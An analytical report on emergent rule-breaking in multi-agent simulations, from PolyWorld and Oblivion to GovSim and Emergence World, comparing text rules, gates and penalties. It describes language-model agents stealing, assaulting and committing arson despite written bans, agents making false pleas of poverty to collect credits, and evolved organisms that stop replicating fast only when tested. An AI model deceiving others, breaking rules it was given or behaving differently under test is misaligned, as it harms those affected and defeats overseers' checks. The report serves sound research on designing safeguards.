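# Emergent rule-breaking in open-ended multi-agent simulations and the limits of prohibitions added afterwards

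## What these simulations are and how a rule can be put into one

An open-ended multi-agent simulation is a program that runs a number of agents in a small artificial world, often a town, with no fixed task and no end point. An agent is a program that observes the world and chooses its own actions. In recent work, it usually chooses them using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers build these worlds to see what groups of agents do when nobody scripts them. The agents sometimes steal, lie, attack one another or use up shared resources, and designers often respond by writing a rule against the act they have just seen.

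A very mild example comes from Smallville, the simulated town that started this line of work. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents among houses, shops, a café and a college dormitory. The dormitory had a one-person bathroom, and some agents walked in when it was occupied. The researchers attributed this to the agents assuming that the bathroom was for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually are. They suggested that changing its description to "one-person bathroom" would probably fix the problem, but they did not test this. A few agents also entered shops after closing time.

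### Two early worlds

Smallville ran for two game days. Each agent began with one paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances, and the designers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about the party through conversation and five came. Park and colleagues found the agents, if anything, too polite and cooperative, which they attribute to how developers train chat models to follow instructions. They caution that when they describe agents as doing things or going places, the verbs are shorthand and don't imply human-like agency. The same applies to "steal" and "obey" below.

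A year later the company Altera moved the idea into the video game Minecraft. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran societies of between ten and more than 1,000 agents, although the largest runs overloaded the game server and the results on culture and religion come from a single run with 500 agents. In twenty-minute runs of a smaller experiment, 25 agents lived under a written constitution that required them to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest at set times. There were no guards or police to enforce this, but the agents still paid roughly 20% on average. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, a vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. When the experimenters kept the constitution fixed, payments stayed level.

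So words alone can steer a population of agents, at least for a while. However, this was an easy test, because the agents received a signal each time tax fell due, ten times in a run. The average also may not show whether individual agents evaded tax.

### How an agent takes a turn

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A second piece of software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, makes it an agent. The harness writes the model's input, reads its output, runs the tools the model calls, keeps track of the current state, and then repeats these steps. A rule can be added at several points in this loop.

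Each turn begins with the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of the same name with ten agents, where the harness assembles a new prompt for every turn. Some parts of the prompt, such as the guidelines on how to act, are the same for all agents. The harness fills in the rest from a database: the agent's name and role, the time, who is nearby, how much energy and money the agent has, and what it remembers.

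Memory needs a mechanism of its own, because a long-lived agent accumulates far more experience than a prompt can usefully hold. Smallville kept a full list of each agent's observations in plain sentences and gave every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three, and puts the highest-scoring memories that fit into the prompt. Two or three times a game day, the model also draws general conclusions from recent entries, and the program adds these to the list as new memories.

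Other worlds handle memory differently. Emergence World keeps a timestamped log of events, diaries that each agent writes and rereads, and a record of the agent's relations with each of the others. In the AI Village, a long-running project of the non-profit AI Digest, each agent summarises every session in a text document, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Under scoring like Smallville's, a rule that an agent has only heard in conversation reaches a later prompt only if it scores high enough against other memories to be included, whereas a rule in the fixed part of the prompt is always present.

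The model then chooses an action. Smallville's agents described theirs in a sentence, such as that they were making espresso, and the program used a language model to work out what this did to the coffee machine. Newer worlds mostly use tools, which are named functions with defined inputs. An agent in Emergence World has more than 120, for actions such as walking, speaking, voting and paying. It can act only through these tools, one call at a time, and it ends its turn with a call that records its mood. The harness discards any other text in its final reply.

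The last step is the effect. The simulation's code, often called the engine or runtime, receives the call, checks whether its conditions are met and, if they are, changes the world, for example by lowering a balance, burning a building or delivering a message. Nearby agents perceive the event and remember it, which can affect what they do on their own turns.

### Norms, violations and late prohibitions

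A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, of what the agents in a group may, must or must not do. Researchers were studying rules for software agents, in a field called normative multi-agent systems, well before language models could act as agents. In this field, *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) defines norms as mechanisms that enable an agent to require certain behaviour of others, and lists rewards and punishments among their properties.

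An emergent violation is an unscripted breach of a norm, arising from the agents' needs, tools and interactions. A late prohibition is a ban that designers write by hand after seeing the behaviour it forbids. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) gives the usual account, in which norms begin either with designers at design time or with agents while the system runs, then spread from agent to agent and are enforced. A late prohibition fits this account a little awkwardly because it comes from designers but arrives after the agents have formed habits and memories without it.

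People use "rule-breaking" for three situations that call for different responses. The clearest is when an agent does something its prompt prohibits. This is evidence of how well written instructions control the agent's behavior, and adding more of them may not help.

The Smallville agents broke an unwritten expectation about the bathroom. The designers knew the room held one person, but the agents had no way of knowing, so their behaviour shows a lack of information, not defiance. Adding a few words might be enough to fix this.

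Sometimes no norm existed until an observer objected. Many Smallville agents at first chose the café for lunch, but some began going to a nearby bar after learning about it. The designers had intended the bar for gatherings later in the day and listed the lunches among the agents' erratic behaviour, though they allowed that the town might have "spontaneously developed an afternoon drinking habit". The line between this and the bathroom case is not sharp, since the designers had an intention both times. But the bathroom's capacity is a fact about the building, while the proper hour for a bar is a matter of custom, and the agents might have been forming their own. A ban on bar lunches would create a norm, and it would be odd to count the earlier lunches as violations of it.

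### One act, three places for a rule

Theft is a convenient example because Emergence World has a dedicated tool for it, `steal_compute_credits`. Agents spend ComputeCredits, the town's money, to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. A thief who stands close enough to a victim takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and then automatically runs home. Akkil and colleagues foresaw theft and included the tool to create moral dilemmas. They therefore banned theft from the start, but a ban added later would have to go into one of the same places.

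**A text rule** is a prohibition in words that the agent can read and still disobey. Emergence World has two against theft. The prompt describes stealing as "not recommended, is illegal, risky and may damage your relationships", and the description of the stealing tool calls it a criminal act. Both texts act on the model's input. They can make the model less likely to call the tool, but if it does, the engine moves the credits just as it would without the rule. Awkwardly, the sentence forbidding theft also gives the tool's name and the inputs it takes.

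**A gate** is a check in the simulation's program that blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town. In one condition, the program checked every tool call and blocked all calls to the crime tools, including theft. An agent could still decide to steal and make the call, but the program logged a blocked attempt and the victim kept the money.

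The original town also had many gates, though none against crime. Voting tools worked only in the town hall, and a call from elsewhere failed whatever the agent's reasoning. The theft tool worked only if the thief and the victim were in the same place, but the engine did not check whether the theft was legal, which was left to the text.

**A penalty** is a sanction imposed on an agent after someone has detected and proven a violation. In other conditions of the rebuilt town, the theft went through and the thief received the credits, but a victim or witness could then report it. In one version, the program accepted a matching report of theft as proven with a probability of 0.211, based on police clearance rates in New South Wales. In another, it looked for the theft in a signed record of every action. If the theft was proven, the thief was sanctioned immediately. The original town had a police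 station and a tool for filing complaints, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that reports there had no effect, so the text of the rule was the only safeguard against theft.

A penalty can fail at more points than a gate can. Someone must notice the theft and report it, the report must succeed, and the sanction must then change what the thief does next. For a language-model agent, that last step depends mostly on the prompt. Unless the penalty removes the agent's means to offend, it can influence later choices only as information in a later turn, much as a text rule does.

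### Regimentation and enforcement

The older literature has names for two of these. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes regimentation, which makes it impossible to violate a norm, from enforcement, which reacts after the system detects that an agent has violated or fulfilled one. A gate is regimentation and a penalty is enforcement. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) instead treats enforcement as the general term and divides it into regimentation and sanctioning. This report uses enforcement in the narrower sense.

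In train travel, a barrier that opens only for a ticket regiments the norm that passengers pay before boarding, while a fine enforces it. If a passenger refuses to pay the fine, a guard can put them off the train, so one norm backs up another. *Governing Governance* (2017), which uses the example of the fine and the guard, gives two reasons not to rely on hard constraints like the barrier everywhere. They may be impossible to build, and they leave no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency.

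A rule that exists only as text, with nothing to enforce it, fits neither category. It is probably closest to what the same literature calls self-enforcement, in which agents hold themselves to the norm, roughly as the taxpayers in *Project Sid* did.

### Two senses of "guarantee"

Designers who add a rule usually want to claim something about the future, such as that theft will stop. They can have two quite different grounds for that claim.

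*Reasoning about Norms Revision* models a multi-agent system as a set of states with transitions between them. In the simulated town, a state is everything the database holds at one moment, a transition is what happens when the engine carries out a call, and a run is a path through the states. Let *R* be the set of all runs that the program permits, and let *P* be the property "no theft call takes effect". In the strict sense, a rule guarantees *P* if *P* holds for every run in *R*. Regimentation achieves this by making the paths that violate *P* inaccessible. This guarantee depends only on the program, so it still holds after a change of model, under a hostile prompt or over a run of ten years, provided that the check is correct and no theft call can reach the engine without going through it.

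A text rule doesn't change *R*. It makes some paths less likely, but every path that contains a theft is still there. A penalty also leaves those paths in place, but changes what follows the theft. With rules like these, a designer can report at most that *P* held in the runs so far, which can be good evidence but not a guarantee. If the true chance of a theft somewhere in a run were 45%, five independent runs would still all be free of theft about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05). This calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble the past ones, with the same model, prompts and neighbours.

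The strict sense also covers only *P* as written. An agent can still get its neighbours' credits by falsely claiming to be penniless and collecting gifts. It uses only the tools for speaking, and its neighbours use the tool for paying, so a gate on the theft tool doesn't prevent this.

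## Earlier simulations that went wrong and how their designers repaired them

Designers were repairing simulations whose agents misbehaved long before those agents used language models. In four well-known cases from 1994 to 2024, the agents chose actions through evolved neural networks, hand-written goals, training on a reward and, most recently, a language model. The underlying problem was much the same each time, while the repairs varied more. An act available to the agents served their aim, and their choices did not reflect its real downsides.

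### PolyWorld and the free newborn

Larry Yaeger described PolyWorld, a flat simulated world of small organisms, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), while working at Apple. A small neural network controls each organism, and the organism's genes determine the network's layout. Organisms need energy for everything they do, including neural activity, and they replace what they use by eating food that grows around the world.

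The organisms have seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, changing their field of view and changing the brightness of the front of their bodies. When two organisms overlap and both try to mate, they produce a child with a mixture of their genes. Once a population sustains itself through births, no score rewards any particular behaviour, and genes persist if their carriers survive and breed.

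Yaeger included predation on purpose. Each organism has two energy stores, and an attack drains only one of them. When that store reaches zero, the organism dies and becomes food containing the energy left in the other store, so a victim that dies quickly can still provide plenty of energy.

Some runs produced organisms that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals". They never went far from their parents or offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions of the program, in which parents did not have to supply a newborn's energy. Suppose a child starts life with 100 units of energy. If its parents supply none of it, every birth adds 100 units to the colony, and breeding becomes a source of food because a neighbour that kills and eats the child can collect much of that energy.

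Yaeger fixed this by taking a child's 100 units of energy from the parents' own stores. A gene sets the fraction of its remaining energy that an organism gives to a child, and the child starts with the sum of the two contributions. Eating the child can therefore return at most what the parents gave, minus the energy spent on mating and fighting. After this change the behaviour shrank to "only an occasional flare-up" near the corners of the world, where organisms with poor motor skills tended to collect.

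The colonies still emerged when Yaeger removed the food that a dead organism normally leaves behind. He concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates, rather than the food organisms got by farming their young. A designer who responded to the killing by making carcasses inedible would therefore have stopped organisms from eating the dead but not from forming colonies. This may also be why deducting energy from the parents reduced the behaviour without ending it, since a crowded corner is still a good place to find a mate.

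Yaeger's evidence is informal. He reports what he saw across many runs without counting colonies before and after the change, and he was developing the code almost continuously. He also describes a more systematic check, in which PolyWorld plots the difference between food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum. This ratio should settle near zero if the world conserves energy, so a lasting imbalance can point to a leak before anyone has guessed how the organisms will exploit it.

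### Radiant AI and the dead merchant

The characters in Bethesda's 2006 role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* run on a system called Radiant AI. In GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Interview*, the developer Gavin Carter says that more than 1,000 characters have 24-hour schedules that include sleeping, eating, working and reading. Each character acts independently to carry out the tasks on its schedule. Unlike PolyWorld's organisms, these characters neither evolve nor learn, so any trouble comes from the goals and actions that the developers gave them.

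GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on the game, about the best-known incident. One quest sends the player to a merchant who sells skooma, a fictional drug. During testing, players would arrive to find the merchant dead. Characters from the local skooma den had none of the drug and were killing the merchant to get it. Pagliarulo said the developers had to tone down this kind of behaviour because it broke their quests.

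Pagliarulo tells this as a funny anecdote, with no log and no count of how often it happened. Other developers' recollections loosely fit it. Carter once accidentally changed the rule for when townspeople go to find lunch, then loaded the game and found the entire town in one place. FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an enormous investment* reports a recollection by the designer Bruce Nesmith about *Skyrim*, the next game in the series. When the team presented early plans for expanding Radiant AI, the creative director, Todd Howard, asked whether they had "any ideas that don't involve murder".

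If Pagliarulo's story is accurate, it is fairly clear that nothing in the characters' choices reflected the designers' reason for wanting the merchant alive, which was that a player would need him later. To the characters from the den, he was just someone who had skooma. The designers could, for example, have stocked the den with skooma, which would have removed the motive, or made the merchant impossible to kill, which would have been a gate. Pagliarulo says only that they toned the behaviour down.

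The released game was much calmer. GamesBeat's writer played it for more than 200 hours and could readily recall only one strange event, a fight to the death between two archers. The writer complains that the characters seem lobotomised and would have liked an option to restore the earlier settings. That is one player's opinion, and some odd behaviour remained. PC Gamer's *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips explain how Oblivion NPCs work* relays a video maker's explanations of characters who steal food when hungry. Still, the developers probably protected their quests partly by giving up some of the unpredictability that made the system interesting.

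### Hide-and-seek and the moving box

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent's neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Each hider gains 1 point per time step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40%.

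Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The world contains boxes and ramps, but the agents get no reward for touching them.

The two teams developed a series of strategies in response to each other. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

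After 380 million games in total, the seekers found another way into the shelter. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. This works because the move action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is standing on the ground, and if the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person on a crate cannot do this because they need something outside the crate to push against, a requirement the simulator left out.

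The designers could have closed the loophole by letting agents push only while touching the floor. In the main experiment they left the physics unchanged, and the hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building their shelter. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

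By locking the ramps, the hiders stopped the seekers from carrying them to the shelter. But the seekers still had the same aim and could still push without touching the ground. The locked ramp even helped them by giving them a way onto the box.

To keep agents within a reasonable space, Baker and colleagues penalised any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square with a reward of −10. If the program applies this at every step, even a perfectly hidden hider receives a net −9 for each step outside, so hiding there is never worthwhile. Yaeger had used a harsher penalty in one version of PolyWorld, where organisms died if they crossed the edge of the world. The first population to cope evolved a rapid turning motion, which kept it away from the edges while still bringing it into contact with food and mates.

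Crossing a boundary is easy to penalise because the program knows every agent's position exactly. The crossing is also the whole harm that the designer wants to prevent, so agents cannot cause that harm in another way.

### GovSim and the empty lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could share a resource without destroying it. Its simulation, GovSim, puts five agents in charge of a lake, a pasture or a river. In the fishing version, the agents need income and earn 1,000 dollars per ton of fish. Their prompt sets the goal of making as much money as possible over many months. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons. The program then reveals all the catches, and the agents can discuss them.

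The lake holds up to 100 tons, and whatever is left after fishing doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Let *h* be the stock at the start of a month. The most that the group can take without shrinking the stock is the largest *x* for which

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

which gives *x* = *h*/2. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 each. There isn't much room for error. If all five take 11 tons a month, the stock goes from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month.

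An individual agent still has a reason to take more. Suppose each of the five agents has been catching 10 tons and one takes 11. The lake is left with 49 tons and refills only to 98, so the group must catch 48 tons the next month, instead of 50, for the lake to refill completely. If the agents share that 2-ton loss equally, the one who took more is still 0.6 tons ahead, and each of the other four is 0.4 tons behind. Unlike giving birth in early PolyWorld, taking more carries a penalty in this world, but most of it falls on others and it arrives later.

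Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings, for up to twelve months. Eight of the thirteen models in their main results never sustained the resource for all twelve months, and several emptied it in the first month of every run. Those groups earned 20 tons per agent, when sustainable fishing would have given them 120. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6.

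Their explanation is that most of the models could not work out how their choices would affect the group in the long term. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest without any discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, but this is only a correlation, and more capable models are likely to be better at many things. Discussion also helped. Among the four models that did best, groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

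To repair this, the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. The sentence draws on universalisation, the idea in moral philosophy that one should judge an act by what would happen if everybody did it. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two combinations of model and setting that already lasted the full year.

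The sentence states what would happen if everyone did the same, instead of asking the agents to imagine it. It also includes the safe limit, which the program calculates for them. In the river version, for example, it includes a warning against each factory producing more than 10 units. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same wording as an instruction given while the agents decide how much to harvest. The improvement could therefore come from the moral framing, from the number, or from both, so it isn't clear evidence of successful moral reasoning. The number may well explain most of the improvement, since the models were so bad at finding a sustainable amount by themselves. A prompt that posed the question without giving the answer would help to separate the two effects.

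Another test suggests a limit to what better arithmetic can do. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into habits for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The number of runs that survived the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, and the average gain nearly halved. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed it with the group.

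All of these scores come from models released by May 2024, so they are not a guide to what current models do. Current models can easily calculate half of 100 and divide it by five, and it would be surprising if they still emptied the lake in the first month because they failed to do that calculation. Later work has moved towards a different problem, which is how a group deals with a member who knowingly takes too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study how agents govern themselves.

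### Correcting the cost or forbidding the act

DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An open-ended world may have no stated objective, but what the program counts can similarly differ from what the designer cares about.

Let *b* be what an agent gains from an act, *c* what the agent loses by it, and *k* the further harm that the designer cares about but the agent does not bear. An agent that pursues its aim well chooses the act with the highest *b* − *c*, regardless of *k*. If the designer makes the agent bear *k* too, the agent compares *b* − *c* − *k* instead. This correction covers every act that causes the harm, including acts that nobody has thought of, as long as the program deducts for the harm itself. If the designer forbids the act instead, the agent takes the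 next best one, which may do the same harm (displacement).

Yaeger's repair is a good example of correcting how much energy an action takes. Parents lost energy for every birth, whatever the organisms later did with the newborn, so he did not need to define cannibalism.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, includes an experiment in which a prohibition failed. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever one mutated, the system tested it in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

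Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test resembled the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could then benefit outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, as it ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This was still a prohibition, but it applied directly to faster replication in the normal environment, whereas the earlier versions applied to how an organism behaved in a test.

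Whether a repair uses a penalty or a ban probably matters less than whether it targets the harm itself or only a visible sign of it. Correcting a penalty can also fail, because each patch adds only the penalty that someone has noticed is missing. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an evolutionary program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point, which their model of the forces had failed to rule out. They patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

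Bans sometimes work. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them on tests. Given a sorting program to fix, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the test did not count an empty list as out of order. When researchers limited the use of processor time, it produced programs that slept forever. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or disallowing certain behaviours. This story and the others can't be used to estimate how often either approach succeeds, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions for a collection about surprises.

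For some harms, no penalty seems adequate. Even with a heavy penalty for killing the merchant in *Oblivion*, a desperate enough character would still kill him and break the quest for some players. If the designers needed him alive in every game, making it impossible to kill him would have been a more sensible repair.

Language-model agents add a difficulty that PolyWorld and hide-and-seek did not have. When births take more energy in PolyWorld, the population changes without any organism understanding why, because those that waste energy tend to leave fewer descendants. Reinforcement learning similarly makes penalised actions rarer. The models in GovSim did not evolve or train during a run. Their prompts already explained how the fish reproduce, with a worked example, and most of them overfished anyway. For such agents, penalising an action or correcting how much of a resource it uses works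 only if the model acts on what it reads.

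## Emergence World: five towns with the same written prohibitions

The fishing groups in GovSim emptied a lake that no rule protected, but the agents in Emergence World had written prohibitions from the first turn. Their behaviour is therefore more direct evidence of the effect of such rules. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of the town in 2026, planned 15 days for each, and varied only the language model behind the agents. The agents in one town committed no crimes, those in another committed several hundred, and those in a third were all dead within four days.

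The study shows fairly clearly that the same prohibition can work on one model and fail on another. It shows much less clearly how far the violence arose by itself, because the prompt encouraged some of the acts it called criminal.

### How the towns worked

Each of the five towns had ten agents, whose names, jobs and profiles were the same in every town. Four of the towns used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Every town had more than 40 places and followed New York's clock and weather. The agents could read real news and search the internet. They had more than 120 tools, about 30 of which were always available. Others became available when they were relevant to an agent's recent reasoning, or only in certain places, such as research tools in the library.

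The town had no shared goal, but each agent had four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), which its prompt displayed as scores from 0 to 100. Energy was the urgent one because it fell constantly, and agents had to go home to recharge. Recharging cost ComputeCredits, and each agent started with three. Every few days, agents could earn more by presenting their recent work at a monument called Victory Arch, where the others voted on who deserved a grant. They could also get credits by asking for gifts or stealing.

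The agents could also make laws. A proposal passed when 70% of all agents supported it, and since the proposer's support counted automatically, six more votes were enough in a full town. A system agent outside the town then carried out the decision, which could be to amend the constitution, add a tool or remove an agent. An agent could therefore die by vote as well as by running out of energy. Akkil and colleagues describe one agent, Mira, that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

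### Where the prohibitions stood

According to Akkil and colleagues, every agent received the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, through the constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions. The texts they published cover these rules unevenly. The constitution's five original articles deal with amendments, civic duties, contribution, identity and the economy, and don't ban theft, violence or arson. The prompt has one line against violence and one against theft. The ban on arson is in the description of the arson tool, which calls it "an extreme criminal act".

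None of these texts bans lying or hoarding. Akkil and colleagues define one of their measures, which covers deception, as counting acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". So the towns test written bans on violence, theft and arson, but not really a ban on lying.

For those three acts, the rule was placed about as well as a text rule can be. The model received the tool descriptions when it chose a tool, so the text that made punching illegal was always in an agent's input before it could punch anyone. The same description warned that assault "may result in consequences", but the engine imposed none, and complaints to the police had no effect.

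This was deliberate. One of the research questions Akkil and colleagues list in the project's documentation is whether agents can create, follow and enforce their own laws without an external authority. According to the theft tool's description, the victim and anyone nearby would know who the thief was. Any penalty therefore had to come from the other agents, who could retaliate, refuse to help or try to pass a law.

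### What happened in each town

The table combines results from the research paper with the crime totals that Akkil and colleagues gave in the company's announcement. The proposal counts come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. A hard violation is an act, such as punching or stealing, that an agent commits through a dedicated tool, so the log records it directly.

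| Town | Agents alive at the end | Hard violations | Proposals | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok | 0, within four days | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 2 | no votes cast | 0 |

Gizmodo treats the percentages as the share of proposals that passed, while Akkil and colleagues define them as the share of votes cast in favour. The Claude town's figures fit only the second definition. Its agents cast 332 votes, and 98% of that is about 325. At six votes per proposal, 325 votes could pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals, or 93%. By that definition, the town cast only about seven votes against proposals in 15 days, which Akkil and colleagues regard as rubber-stamping.

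Much of the press coverage singled out Grok, but the Gemini town seems to have been about as violent, and it lasted much longer. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, put the Grok town's 180 crimes and its extinction in the headline. The Grok town had 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini town had 683 in 15 days, which is roughly 46 a day in each. The Grok agents were dying off during those four days, so each surviving agent may have been committing more. But violations made up a slightly larger share of all actions in the Gemini town, at 5.3% against 4.6%.

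Results from the other towns don't support blaming the Grok agents' deaths on their own violence. The Gemini town had the most crime but no deaths, while every agent died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had almost no crime. Punches did not kill in this world. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the released logs that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, and that some agents died while they still had credits to recharge with. Theft and arson could have contributed by taking credits or closing a building for four hours, but nobody has shown that they caused the collapse.

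The GPT-5-mini town's total of two crimes is weak evidence of obedience, because agents that do very little will break few rules. Its agents collectively used only about a fifth of the standard tools and a quarter of the buildings, and they failed to keep themselves alive.

In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, based on their announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Some models also behaved differently in this town than among copies of themselves, and Akkil and colleagues call this change normative drift.

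### The Grok town's first 90 minutes

Violence in the Grok town began on the first day, according to an excerpt from the town's log. At 18:25 Blackbox, the town's intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, its conflict mediator, and said "Pay for that." Anchor punched back within the same minute and told Blackbox that it would "punch the complacency out".

At 19:33 Flora, the resource strategist, intimidated Anchor and complained about tax evaders. Five minutes later Flora stole Anchor's credits. Anchor called Flora a thief and threatened a town-wide bounty unless Flora repaid double the amount. By the end of the day five agents had committed violations, and agents kept punching, intimidating and stealing for as long as the town lasted.

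Most of these acts were responses to earlier ones. Where complaints achieve nothing, a victim's quickest response is to hit back, which is itself a crime, so a single punch can lead to a long series of violations. The prompt probably helped to keep quarrels going, because it listed the agent's tensions with particular neighbours, alongside its friendships, every time the agent chose an action.

### Why the crime figures disagree

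The totals of 683, 183 and 352 come from the announcement by Akkil and colleagues. Angelo repeats the first two, and Desmarais also reports the 352 in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. Both articles rely on the company's count, so they do not independently confirm it.

In their research paper, Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 explicit violations to the mixed town's ten agents, 115 fewer than the number of crimes given in the announcement. Flora committed 114 of the 237 and Mira 102, and both ran on Gemini. The other eight agents committed 21 in total.

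A change of definition may explain part of the gap. The paper counts successful punches, thefts and arsons, whereas the project's documentation, also by Akkil and colleagues, lists intimidation under the same indicator. This would explain the difference if only the larger figure included threats, but the breakdown of the 237 includes at least one. The single act of violence it lists for Kade, one of the two Claude agents, was an intimidation according to the log.

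The paper also gives conflicting figures for Flora's arsons, with 28 in the breakdown and 56 in a narrative appendix. The higher number fits the other reported events better. On the tenth day Kade accused Flora of having burned 27 buildings, and the appendix reports 12 on the twelfth day, which makes 39, already more than 28. Adding the missing 28 fires to the breakdown brings the total to 265, still 87 short of the announced figure. Intimidations could account for the remainder, but this is a guess.

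Akkil and colleagues produced a third, still larger set of counts by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify each of the 70,489 actions from the five towns, in batches of 50. It flagged 1,018 violations in the Gemini town, 600 in the mixed town, 414 in the Grok town, 29 in the Claude town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. These are counts of flagged actions rather than separate crimes, so if an agent stole credits and then recorded the theft in its memory, the classifier could flag both. It also flagged failed attempts.

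The ratio of the classifier's total to the announced number of crimes also varies, from about 1.5 for the Gemini town to 2.3 for the Grok town and more than 11 for the GPT-5-mini town, so there is no simple way to convert one measure into the other. Akkil and colleagues rightly do not use the classifier's output as a measure of hard violations.

In every set of figures, the Gemini town had the most violations, followed by the mixed town and then the Grok town, and the Claude town had no hard violations. The exact totals are less reliable. In particular, the announcement's figure of 352 is not comparable with someone else's count of only punches, thefts and fires.

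### False pleas of poverty

The Claude town has no recorded hard violations, but its record on honesty is imperfect. An agent commits a soft violation through permitted actions, such as lying in ordinary speech. No tool call identifies the violation, so someone has to infer it from what the agent said.

Akkil and colleagues took the actions that their classifier had flagged as deceptive and checked each one against the world's records. The most useful record was the credit ledger, which lists every transfer, theft and reward with its time. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. In the Grok town, for instance, Mira claimed to be dying with zero energy while holding about 15 credits.

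The audit confirmed 18 of these false pleas about money in the Claude town, which had no hard violations. It confirmed seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town, three in the Gemini town and none in the GPT-5-mini town.

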